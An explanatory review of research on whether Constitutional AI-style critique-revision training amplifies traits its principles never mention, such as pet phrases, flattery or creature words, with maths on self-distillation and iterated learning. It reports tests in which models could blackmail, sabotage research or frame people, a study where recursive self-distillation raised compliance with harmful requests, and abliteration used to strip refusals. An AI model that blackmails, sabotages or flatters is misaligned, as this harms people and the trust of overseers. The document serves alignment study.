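# Does critique-revision self-training amplify traits that its principles never mention?

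## How does critique-revision training work?

Critique-revision training changes a language model's behaviour with very little human labelling. A developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains a model on the rewritten answers so that it gives similar answers straight away, without the critique. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains its objections, using around ten written principles instead of the tens of thousands of human judgements that the usual method needed.

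Such a short list of principles leaves out most of how a model behaves. The model that writes the revisions also has favorite phrases, a preferred tone, leanings on contested questions and perhaps a tendency to flatter or deceive. It writes all the answers in the training data, so the question is whether training on them strengthens these traits as well as the ones the principles target.

### Some training terms

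A language model begins as a pretrained or "base" model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the desired answer to each training prompt more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate preference model to predict their choices. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

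Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, works from the same kind of comparison and skips the preference model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

−log σ( β log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)) )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a reference copy of it, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference copy. Because the formula compares two answers, a habit that turns up equally in both should roughly cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning has no such comparison and makes everything in the target answer more probable, habits included.

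Finally, many smaller projects train LoRA adapters. They freeze the model's original weights and train a small set of extra matrices that modify them, which takes far fewer computing resources than changing every weight.

### From a harmful answer to a training example

Bai and colleagues begin with an assistant trained by RLHF on human comparisons that rewarded only helpfulness, so it tends to go along with harmful requests. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant agrees and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers note that the advice is fabricated.

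The researchers then ask the model, in the same conversation, to identify ways in which its last response is harmful, unethical, toxic, illegal and so on. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers next ask it to rewrite the response without any such content. The model's new response advises the user against hacking the neighbour's wifi and warns that doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy and could lead to legal trouble.

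A "principle" here is really a pair of requests, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them, all about harmlessness and many of them close to one another, and drew one at random for each revision step. The revision then takes the place of the first answer and the cycle runs again, up to four times per prompt. Since the model sometimes lost track and wrote a critique where a revision belonged, the researchers also put a few worked examples of critiques and revisions in front of it. (Whether the critique contributes much is a separate matter; in their tests it helped small models and made little difference to large ones.)

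Each training example pairs the user's original question with the revised answer and omits the first answer, the critique request, the critique and the revision request. The writing model samples a revision r from p(r | x, a, c, k), where x is the prompt, a the first answer, c the principle and k the critique. Training then minimises −log p(r | x) for the learning model. For example, the learning model trains on a question about wifi followed by a polite refusal, as if the assistant had refused at the outset.

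The learner has to infer the principle from examples, and nothing in a training pair marks which features of the revision the principle called for. Advising against the break-in follows from the principle, but the wording "I strongly advise against it" comes from the model that wrote the revision, and another model might well have phrased it differently. Training treats both as equally part of the target.

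### How much data, and how much of it went through a principle

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 from a few examples. Four revisions per prompt gave 731,324 revised answers. To keep the trained model useful, the team added 135,296 human-written helpfulness prompts with two answers each, for another 270,592 answers. All sampling ran at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Training took one epoch, a single pass through the data, at a constant learning rate half that of pretraining.

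The helpfulness answers matter for this question because they went into the training set as the helpful model wrote them, with no principle, critique or revision applied. Bai and colleagues say in their introduction that they fine-tuned on the final revisions of the red-team prompts, but in their method section that they used the revisions from every step. The method section is more likely right, because they also describe a series of models trained on revisions up to the first, second, third and fourth. If all four revisions of each prompt were included, the helpfulness answers made up about 27 per cent of the examples. If only the final ones were, the share would be nearer 60 per cent. Either way, a phrase the helpful model overuses could reach the newly trained model through ordinary helpful answers as easily as through revised ones, and a study of the full recipe has to separate those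 two routes.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions made less obvious improvements, though a preference model's harmlessness scores rose with each one, while its scores for helpfulness alone fell. The model trained in this supervised stage was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant but more harmful than an assistant also trained on human harmlessness labels.

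Bai and colleagues meant the critique-revision stage mainly as a better starting point for a second stage, which uses reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model picks the less harmful one under a randomly drawn principle. A preference model learns from those choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, and supplies the reward. When the researchers overtrained models in this second stage, the models became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to red-team prompts. Constitutional AI can therefore amplify a stock phrase, but a learned reward drove the effect here, so this result doesn't show whether the critique-revision stage would do the same.

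### Who writes and who learns

In the introduction and method sections of their paper, Bai and colleagues say that a helpful RLHF model writes the answers, critiques and revisions, and that a pretrained model is then fine-tuned on the revised responses. Their abstract says that they fine-tune "the original model," which sounds as though one model both writes the text and trains on it. The two-model account is more reliable because it appears three times, once next to the training settings. They also explain that their RLHF models are trained directly from pretrained ones, so the model fine-tuned on the revisions is probably the same pretrained model that the RLHF model was trained from.

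How to interpret a result depends on where the writing model acquired the habit in question. If it acquired the habit in pretraining, the learner already has it before seeing any revisions. If it acquired the habit during RLHF, such as an eagerness to please, the pretrained learner lacks it and can pick it up only from the revised text.

In critique-revision training, the model that writes the training text (the writer) and the model trained on it (the learner) can be the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved weights, different models with a common pretrained ancestor, or unrelated models. In the first two cases, the writer and learner share an initialization. This matters mainly because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text whose visible content has nothing to do with it.

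*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University, uses the closest recent copy of the original arrangement. It compares two constitutions that the researchers distilled from human feedback. They had Mistral-Instruct-v0.1, a small instruction-following model, answer 2,000 red-team prompts, criticise its answers and revise them. They then fine-tuned the base model, Mistral-v0.1, on the revisions for one epoch. This is a common-ancestor design with about one per cent of the original number of red-team prompts. Finally, they trained the model with DPO, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to choose between answers.

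Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, kept closer to a single checkpoint. Zhang first trained Llama 3-8B, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. The resulting model answered harmful questions, then criticised and revised its answers, and Zhang used about 10,000 of these conversations for fine-tuning. The paper does not state which weights the fine-tuning started from, but the context suggests the instruction-tuned model, which Zhang names as the starting point in a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. The training text in the follow-up does not come entirely from that model, because GPT-4o-mini, an unrelated model, cleans up the revisions first. Its instructions forbid it to change an answer's meaning or willingness to help, but any sentence it repairs carries some of its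 wording.

A single pipeline can train a model on both another model's outputs and its own. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) use a relative of Constitutional AI to give small open models a persona, such as a sarcastic or a loving one. Instead of using a critique step, they give a persona constitution to GLM 4.5 Air, a model unrelated to the ones in training, and use its answers as the preferred responses in DPO. The rejected responses come from the student model without a constitution. The student then writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on them. Maiya and colleagues deliberately had the same checkpoint write this data and learn from it, citing research on subliminal learning. Both stages use LoRA adapters. Any change in the finished model could come from either stage, which limits what we can learn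 from the pipeline about either data source alone.

Developers of commercial models publish less about critique-revision training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a post about Anthropic's safety training, describes a dataset of conversations in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts a response, then rereads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the responses, and most of the experiments trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base model behind them, so the trained model's lineage varies from run to run. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write synthetic training data, including responses and rankings of responses, all of which can be used to train future versions.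 The company does not say whether those versions share a pretrained ancestor with the Claude that writes their training data.

### What would count as amplification

An unstated disposition is a measurable tendency of the starting model that no principle mentions. Measuring it can be as simple as finding the share of answers that contain a certain phrase, or it can require a special test, such as staging scenarios and recording how often the model lies.

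Deciding whether a tendency is unstated requires checking the templates and worked examples as well as the constitution, because the principles are not the only instructions the model receives. One of the two constitutions that Bell and colleagues tested has ten principles about clarity, detail and polite language, and none about safety. But their revision template includes instructions to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short, whichever principle is used. If the trained model refuses more often or writes less, the change should not be attributed to a hidden disposition of Mistral's.

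Suppose the model that writes the training data uses a pet phrase in 10 per cent of its ordinary answers, and a pretrained learner from the same family hardly ever uses it. If the learner uses the phrase in 5 per cent of its answers after training, the trait has passed on in weakened form, which is called transmission. If it uses the phrase in 10 per cent, the trait has kept its strength, which is persistence. If it uses the phrase in 20 per cent, the trait is stronger than in the model that wrote the data, which is amplification.

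These numbers mean something different if the writer and learner are the same checkpoint. The learner then starts at 10 per cent, so a result of 5 per cent means that training halved the habit's rate, while a result of 10 per cent might mean only that training left it unchanged. The trained model's rate cannot establish transmission here, because the learner already had the trait. Amplification can still be measured in every lineage, as long as the writer and the trained model are tested on the same ordinary prompts, with no constitution included.

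A result of 20 per cent could also arise in two ways. The phrase might appear in 20 per cent of the revisions, perhaps because requests for a politer answer bring it out, and the learner might copy that rate. Or it might appear in 10 per cent of the revisions, as in ordinary answers, and the learner might use it more often than that. Both count as amplification relative to the writer. A developer can address the first by filtering the phrase out of the revisions, but the second has no equally simple fix.

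### Why a developer should care

Developers check revised answers, if at all, against the constitution, so they can miss a trait it doesn't mention. Training on these answers can also change a model's behaviour in situations the answers never depict. In the dataset from Kutasov and colleagues, the user faces a dilemma, while the tests put the model itself in one, with a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Leaving out the step in which Claude rewrites its response raised the rate of misbehaviour on these tests to 19 per cent, which the researchers report as a nineteenfold difference. Rewriting had the effect they wanted here, but unwanted traits might spread in the same way.

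OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports an unwanted trait in a commercial model. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". A reward signal meant to encourage that personality tended to favour answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. During training, mentions rose in almost the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common, some of the model's outputs become data for supervised fine-tuning, and the model then uses the words even more readily. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy option but used creature words more than its predecessor did.

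The habit of mentioning goblins started with a reward, so critique-revision training did not cause it. But in both cases, the model's own text later becomes fine-tuning data. The evidence that this step strengthened the habit is weaker. The company found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 but reports no training run that removed only them, so outsiders can't tell how much the step contributed.

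Zhang's first experiment is closer to the method itself. The training cut the success rate of attacks on the model from 71 to 42 per cent, but the final model also began to end its answers with repeated closing pleasantries. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis that no one had asked for, and argued that such a small model copies these patterns too readily. It is hard to tell whether this was amplification, because Zhang doesn't report how often emojis or looping endings appeared in the model's ordinary answers before the training, and the final model had also gone through a DPO stage. In the follow-up, Zhang removed the emojis and repeated sentences, and the training curves looked healthy. Zhang had not yet run the planned tests of the finished model's answers, so the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

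## Why would a model change by training on its own text?

When a model trains on answers it wrote itself, with nothing added to its prompt and nothing removed from its output, the training doesn't change its behaviour on average. A trait can grow or shrink systematically only if the model writes the answers under different conditions than it learns from them. In critique-revision training, the obvious difference is that the model sees the principle and the critique only when writing. There are several other differences, and some can change a trait even when the critique doesn't affect it.

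### Plain self-imitation has no preferred direction

Supervised fine-tuning raises log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to a training answer y. The gradient ∇ log p(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it fastest. If the model samples the answers itself, the average of that direction over all possible answers is

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y)

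Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The second line holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so changing the weights doesn't change the total.

Suppose a model uses a pet phrase in 10 per cent of its answers. Training on an answer that contains the phrase raises its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the phrase's probability, by an amount proportional to 0.9. Training on an answer without it lowers the log-odds by an amount proportional to 0.1. Because only one answer in ten contains the phrase, the increases and decreases cancel on average.

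Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, use this identity to argue that self-training does not have to make a model more confident. They note that the identity covers only the expected update, so a real run still changes the model a little at random. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which deals with private information that fine-tuning can resurface, gives a more formal proof. The proof requires the sampling and the training loss to cover the same complete answers, including the point where each answer ends. The result may fail if the loss omits part of an answer or weights answers by length.

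If each answer's loss is multiplied by a weight w(y), the terms no longer cancel. The same algebra gives ∇E[w(y)] instead of zero, so training moves the model towards answers with higher weights. For example, dividing each answer's loss by its length favours short answers.

### What upsets the balance

Filtering is the simplest case of weighting, with a weight of 1 for the answers a developer keeps and 0 for the rest. Suppose a politeness filter keeps 60 per cent of the answers that contain the pet phrase and 50 per cent of the others, because the phrase tends to occur in polite answers. If 10 per cent of the answers contained the phrase before filtering, about 12 per cent of the kept answers do. The phrase can become more common without anyone mentioning it, as long as it is correlated with something the filter checks.

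Finite samples add noise. Among 3,000 answers, the share that contain the phrase will typically differ from the true 10 per cent by about half a percentage point, and among 100 answers by about three points. These errors average out to zero across samples, but they accumulate if each round trains the weights that the last round produced. Rare traits are especially likely to be lost, since a trait that appears in 1 per cent of answers has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

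The effect becomes systematic when a model trains on the same small sample more than once, because it then learns those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Sumit and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its answers and answered the same questions again, for five rounds. In the standard version, the model trained on every answer twice per round, and the sampler used top-p truncation at 0.95, which discards the least likely next words once the likelier ones cover 95 per cent of the probability. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are, fell by 60 per cent over four rounds.

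Sumit and colleagues then removed the two suspected causes in turn. Without truncation, the model kept 86 per cent of its entropy per round, against 80 per cent in the standard version. With each answer used only once, it kept 94 per cent. Some of that second gain might reflect less training, so they also ran a control that trained twice on half of the answers, for the same number of steps as the single-use run. It kept 88 per cent. With both changes together, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the fifth, as the identity predicts, though this result comes from a single run. The study also measured confidence and not style, so it only suggests that a sharpened model would use its favourite phrases more often.

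The risk of this amplification was fairly low in the original Constitutional AI recipe, since Bai and colleagues trained for one epoch on text sampled at temperature 1. Smaller projects often use several epochs or a lower temperature, which could make a stock phrase more common even if no principle encourages it.

When a model trains on text it sampled at a low temperature and copies that text faithfully, its majority habits become stronger and its minority habits weaker. Sampling at temperature T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, this divides the log-odds by T. At temperature 0.7, a tendency that the model shows 60 per cent of the time appears in 64 per cent of the samples, while a 10 per cent tendency drops to about 4 per cent.

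Low temperatures can make a 10 per cent habit more common when the model has more than two options, as it usually does. Suppose a model opens 10 per cent of its answers with the same phrase and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly over 90 different openings. The phrase is the most likely opening, and at temperature 0.7 its share rises to 23 per cent. The direction of the change depends on whether the habit is the most likely option at the point where the model chooses, so the share of answers that contain a phrase is not enough to predict it.

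Changing the sampling settings can be enough to change a model that trains on its own text. In *simple self-distillation*, a model writes solutions to coding problems at a chosen temperature and truncation, then trains on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Nobody runs the code or discards wrong solutions. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports that this makes the model better at coding, even with only one solution per problem. The model receives no new information, so the gain must come from how sampling reshaped its distribution.

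Training on only a few kinds of question does not by itself push the model in a particular direction, because the identity holds for each prompt separately. But the training data constrain the model only on the prompts they contain, so its behaviour on other prompts can drift. In the run where Sumit and colleagues found flat entropy on the trivia answers, the model's confidence on a separate set of multiple-choice questions still fell by about seven percentage points relative to its accuracy. If something else is also pushing the model, the choice of prompts determines where that push applies and which neighbouring behaviours it affects. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) saw no loss of safety with randomly generated harmless prompts, but did see one with harmless prompts that they had selected for their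 effect on the weights.

Finally, the writer's weights may differ from the learner's. The learner then trains on samples from a distribution other than its own, and the average update moves it towards the writer. This is the largest departure in the original recipe, because the writer has been through RLHF and the pretrained learner hasn't. When the two models share an initialization, a theorem about subliminal learning suggests that the learner moves towards the writer even in ways that the text doesn't show.

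### Self-distillation and the context gap

The remaining difference is the text that the writer sees and the learner doesn't. Self-distillation uses this deliberately: a model with some extra context acts as the teacher, and the same model without that context is the student. There are two common versions of the loss, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues write in nearly this form:

on-policy loss = E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|x, uₜ) ‖ sg[π(·|x, f, uₜ)] ) ], with y sampled from π(·|x)

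off-policy loss = E[ Σₜ KL( sg[π(·|x, f, uₜ)] ‖ π(·|x, uₜ) ) ], with y sampled from π(·|x, f)

Here x is the prompt, f the extra context and y an answer. The model π gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and uₜ is the part of y before position t. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over tokens drawn from P, which is zero only if P and Q are the same. E averages over sampled answers, and Σₜ sums over positions. The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat its contents as a constant. Without it, the optimiser could also reduce the loss by making the teacher's predictions depend less on f.

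In the on-policy version, the student generates the answers and is trained to match the teacher's distribution at each token. In the off-policy version, the teacher generates the answers and training raises the probability the student assigns to them. Both losses are zero if f is empty, because the teacher and student are then identical. This is the zero-gradient identity applied to whole distributions.

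When the same checkpoint writes the revisions and is trained on them, critique-revision training is off-policy self-distillation, with the first answer, the principle and the critique as the extra context f. Summed over a whole answer, the token-by-token divergences equal the average of log π(y|x, f) − log π(y|x) over revised answers y. The stop-gradient makes the first term a constant, so training can only reduce −log π(y|x), which is the loss on revised answers in Bai and colleagues' recipe. In practice, critique-revision differs in that a developer usually generates the whole dataset before training begins, and the learner is trained on one sampled answer instead of the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the writer and learner have different weights, the gap between them reflects that difference as well as the effect of the context.

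The context gap at a token v is log π(v|x, f, uₜ) − log π(v|x, uₜ). Where it is positive, training makes the token more likely. The gap can be nonzero at tokens unrelated to the principle. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, measured it while Qwen3-1.7B solved maths problems, using on-policy distillation. When the teacher's extra context was a reference solution, the gap was negative at almost every token, even in a solution that was correct throughout. The reference solution used a different method and wording, so the teacher gave lower probability to the student's phrasing as well as its mistakes. When the context was a critique that repeated the correct steps word for word and replaced only the faulty ones, the gap was concentrated around the errors.

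Those measurements come from a handful of example solutions, and a much larger model wrote the critiques. But they suggest that one factor is how much of the original answer the context encourages the model to keep, which a developer can control. When a critique only called a step correct without repeating it, the gap again turned negative across correct steps.

In critique-revision training, the first answer is in the context when the model writes its revision, so the model can easily copy from it. This tends to preserve the model's habits and can also increase them. Suppose the first answer contains the pet phrase 10 per cent of the time, and the revision keeps it nine times out of ten. If the revision also adds the phrase to 4 to 5 per cent of the answers that lacked it, about 13 per cent of revisions will contain it. The principle need not mention or favour the phrase for this to happen,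 because writing each answer again gives the model another opportunity to use it.

### A toy model of repeated rounds

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens if a gap like this recurs over many rounds. Suppose a trait appears in 10 per cent of a model's ordinary answers and in 13 per cent when the critique context is in view. In log-odds, this is a shift of 0.296, from −2.197 to −1.901. Assume that the shift stays the same in every round and that training closes 70 per cent of the gap between the learner and the data.

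In continued training, each round starts from the weights that the last round produced. The trait's log-odds therefore rise by 0.7 × 0.296 = 0.207 every time. In restarted training, the latest model writes the data, but the original weights learn from it. If ℓ₀ is the trait's original log-odds and ℓₙ its log-odds after n rounds, then

ℓₙ₊₁ = ℓ₀ + 0.7 × (ℓₙ + 0.296 − ℓ₀)

| Rounds | Continued training | Restarted training |
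|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 17% | 15% |
| 5 | 24% | 16% |
| 10 | 47% | 18% |

After one round, both kinds of training bring the trait to 12 per cent. That already counts as amplification, though a study would need thousands of test answers to detect it. Continued training reaches about 47 per cent after ten rounds and would reach 88 per cent by round 20. Restarted training levels off near 18 per cent, because every round begins again from the original weights and closes only 70 per cent of the gap between the original model and the data.

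If the context has no effect on the trait, it stays at 10 per cent in both versions. If the context suppresses the trait by the same amount, continued training reduces it to 1.4 per cent after ten rounds, while restarted training settles near 5 per cent. In this model, repetition only compounds the effect of the context, so a critique that happens to discourage a habit would gradually reduce it.

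It also matters whether the writer changes from round to round. Kara and Ersoy kept their teacher at its initial weights throughout. In the toy model, a writer frozen this way always produces the trait in 13 per cent of its revisions, and training on them never takes the learner past that figure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, use a design closer to critique-revision training. The model writes reflections on its own failed attempts, which are added to the teacher's context. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so gains can feed back into the teacher, but with a delay.

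### Iterated learning and prior biases

In the toy model the push comes from the context, but another body of theory attributes it to the learner. Cognitive scientists developed *iterated learning* to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. If every learner has the same slight bias, the language drifts towards it, wherever it started. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this theory to language models that learn from their own output.

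They treat a model as a Bayesian learner with a set of hypotheses h about how to answer, which might differ in how concise the answers are or whether they rhyme. The prior P₀(h) is the probability of each hypothesis before the learner has seen any data. Given data d from the previous generation, the learner updates to P(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) · P₀(h), picks the most probable hypothesis and writes m new examples under it. The next learner starts again from the same prior.

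For large enough m, the hypothesis that generation t chooses is approximately the one that maximises

(average of log p(d|h) over data written under hₜ₋₁) + (1/m) · log P₀(h)

The first term is highest at hₜ₋₁, because no hypothesis explains data better on average than the one that produced it. With this term alone, nothing would change, just as in plain self-imitation. The second term is larger for hypotheses with a higher prior, so each generation moves a little towards them. Ren and colleagues show that after enough generations the chain settles on a peak of the prior. More examples per generation make each move smaller, because the prior has a weight of only 1/m.

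The theory also allows for a filter, an "interaction phase" between learning and writing that can rule out hypotheses that fail at some task. The chain then settles on a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that remain. Ren and colleagues count self-refinement, in which a model improves its answers using its own feedback, as an imperfect filter. On this reading, a constitution rules out harmful ways of answering but leaves open every disposition it doesn't mention, and the model's prior determines which of those the chain settles on. This is the clearest theoretical argument that critique-revision training would amplify unstated traits.

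How far this result applies depends on its assumptions. All generations must share a prior, which fits restarting each generation from the same checkpoint better than continuing to train one model. Learners must also update by Bayes' rule, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning usually doesn't, because developers stop before the model has fully learned the data. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise describes neural networks as still far from idealised Bayesian learners. Ren and colleagues still expect the general trend to hold, since every fine-tuning method makes the training examples more likely, provided that learning increases the model's confidence in its samples. A single pass over exact samples doesn't increase that confidence on average, and entropy stayed flat in the one run where Sumit and colleagues used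 this setup.

The assumption that each learner picks the single most probable hypothesis is just as important. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, credit Griffiths and Kalish with an older result for learners who instead draw a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability. A chain of these learners converges to the whole prior rather than to its peak. If a model's current behaviour already reflects its prior, such a chain leaves that behaviour unchanged. Picking the most probable hypothesis resembles sampling at a very low temperature, so the two results differ in much the same way as exact and sharpened sampling. Experiments would have to show which of the two a given fine-tuning run is closer to.

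The theory also predicts that if developers repeated the original recipe, restarting from the pretrained model each round, the writer's habits from pretraining would last. Habits it acquired during RLHF should tend to fade over the rounds, because they have little support in the pretrained model's prior, unless the critiques keep bringing them back.

### Where a constant shift is doubtful

The toy model's most questionable assumption is that the context shifts a trait's log-odds by the same amount in every round. A filter comes close to doing this. If it keeps 60 per cent of answers with the trait and 50 per cent of those without, it raises the log-odds by log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 however common the trait is, as long as those rates hold. A critique may behave differently. A principle that asks for politeness might lead the model to use its pet phrase in 13 per cent of revisions, regardless of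 how often it uses the phrase by default. The context would then set the phrase's frequency instead of shifting it, and further training would not move it past 13 per cent.

The shift could also change sign between rounds. A critic is unlikely to notice a phrase that appears in one answer out of ten, but it may start to flag the phrase once it opens half of all answers and sometimes appears twice in the same one. The shift could instead grow, since a habit that appears in more of the first answers gives the revisions more to copy. The only way to find out is to measure the gap again after each round.

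Experiments give two reasons to expect irregular behaviour. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on their own text for ten generations, restarting from the same base model each time, and measured how systematically the sentences' structure matched their meaning. This measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, whereas restarted training in the toy model can only approach its final level steadily from one side. They trained for three epochs per generation on text sampled at temperature 0.8, so repetition and sharpening also played a part. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a more troubling case, in which cues that at first reduced a model's compliance with harmful requests, or left it unchanged, raised it over repeated rounds. A constant shift of zero or below cannot produce that, so a developer who measures the context gap only once, before training,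 may get even the direction wrong.

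## How far do critiques follow the model's own inclinations rather than the stated principles?

The size of the context gap depends on what the model writes when it criticises and revises an answer. A principle rules out some revisions but usually leaves many that would satisfy it, and the model chooses among those according to its own habits.

### One principle, two acceptable revisions

In Bai and colleagues' example of a user who wants to hack a neighbour's wifi, the principle called for an answer without harmful or illegal content, and the revision advised against the hacking. Another model might have written: "I love that you asked before trying this! I can't help you get in, but your neighbour might share a guest password." Neither revision helps with the hacking, so both satisfy the principle. The second also flatters the user, and a model trained on thousands of revisions like it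 would learn to treat flattery as part of a good answer.

A broad principle can leave most of a model's choice of answer undetermined. For example, suppose 1 in 16 of a model's ordinary answers to a prompt satisfy the principle, and one particular acceptable answer has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰. Restricting the model to acceptable answers makes that answer 16 times more likely, or 1 in 2³⁶. The principle supplies 4 of the 40 bits needed to pick out the answer, and the model's own distribution supplies the other 36.

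This calculation treats the principle as a pass-or-fail test on answers the model might have given anyway. A real revision can differ more from those answers, because the model's input now includes its own critique. In Zhang's replication, a user asked which bank robbers had been the most effective, and Llama 3-8B began a list with John Dillinger. When prompted to look for harmful content and harmful assumptions, the model generated a critique that identified nothing offensive in the list but criticized the question for seeming to admire criminals. Its revision began with a reminder that crime is serious. A model with different tendencies could have kept the list and added a sentence about the victims.

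More specific principles leave room for the model's habits too. In *Reflect*, a Duke University paper, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models criticise and revise their answers under deliberately unusual constitutions. One principle asks for major events from US history. When a parent wanted help motivating a child to do chores, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a checklist and advised finding a system that suited the family. It then gave itself 1 out of 5 for history and revised the answer. The revised answer brought in the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad, and said that parents must instil these values to make children "productive members of society".

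No principle asks for that lesson, and one in the same constitution even tells the model not to prescribe a single cultural norm. The model had judged the advice about suiting the family to be a strength under that principle, but the revision dropped it. This is one published example, so it can't show how often such additions occur.

### What the original ablations measured

To test whether the critique step affects the results, Bai and colleagues had the model revise its answer directly, without a critique. They scored both kinds of revision with a preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. With small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher. With large models, the researchers report no noticeable difference in their text, but write in the caption to their plot that critiques were always slightly better.

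They also read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. The model apparently didn't need an accurate critique to write a harmless answer, perhaps because it already had a general idea of what one looks like. The experiment suggests that large models could do without the critique. But the request for a direct revision still states the principle, so the experiment doesn't test whether they could do without that too.

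In another ablation, Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. The model may have applied its own notion of harmlessness whichever principle it drew. Many of the principles were also nearly interchangeable, which could also explain the result. A constitution with more distinct principles might give a different result.

Both ablations measured only harmlessness, so the scores would not have shown whether critiques made the revisions more flattering. Bai and colleagues also caution that preference model scores become less reliable at high values, so small differences between high-scoring revisions mean little. These are 2022 results, and a current model would probably write more accurate critiques.

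### When the critic falls back on earlier training

Bell and colleagues compared their method with Self-Refine, a 2023 technique in which a model alternates between giving feedback on its answer and rewriting it. When they ran Self-Refine with its original prompts, the feedback sometimes followed principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of the prescribed constitution. They suspect that the model's earlier training had already aligned it to those principles. They don't report how often the feedback strayed from the constitution, and the original prompts were not written for one, so little in them directed the critic to follow it.

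Better instructions also reduced the drift. Bell and colleagues rewrote the prompts to list every principle, organise the critique by principle and include worked examples. They then tested GPT-4.1-mini on a constitution of twelve unusual principles. With the constitution in its prompt but no self-critique, the model violated a principle in 7.7 per cent of judgements. With the adapted Self-Refine loop, the rate fell to 1.4 per cent, but the process used 28 times as many tokens.

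A principle that contradicts the model's training may have less effect. Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a short constitution and ran their method on 500 red-team prompts. The average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. The answers became more combative, but the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests, and it refused 12 per cent of the queries outright. An unwelcome disposition might persist in the same way, and a principle against it might change little except the tone of the revisions.

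The same instructions can also produce very different critiques in different models. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' refusals with *abliteration*, which removes a single direction from a model's internal activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them, without fine-tuning.

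Llama 3.1 and a reasoning model built on Llama reduced harm the most, and the reasoning model eliminated it in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less. Their critiques often missed that an answer was harmful, and some suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. When Llama 3.1 failed, it had often identified the problem but added a warning instead of removing the dangerous content.

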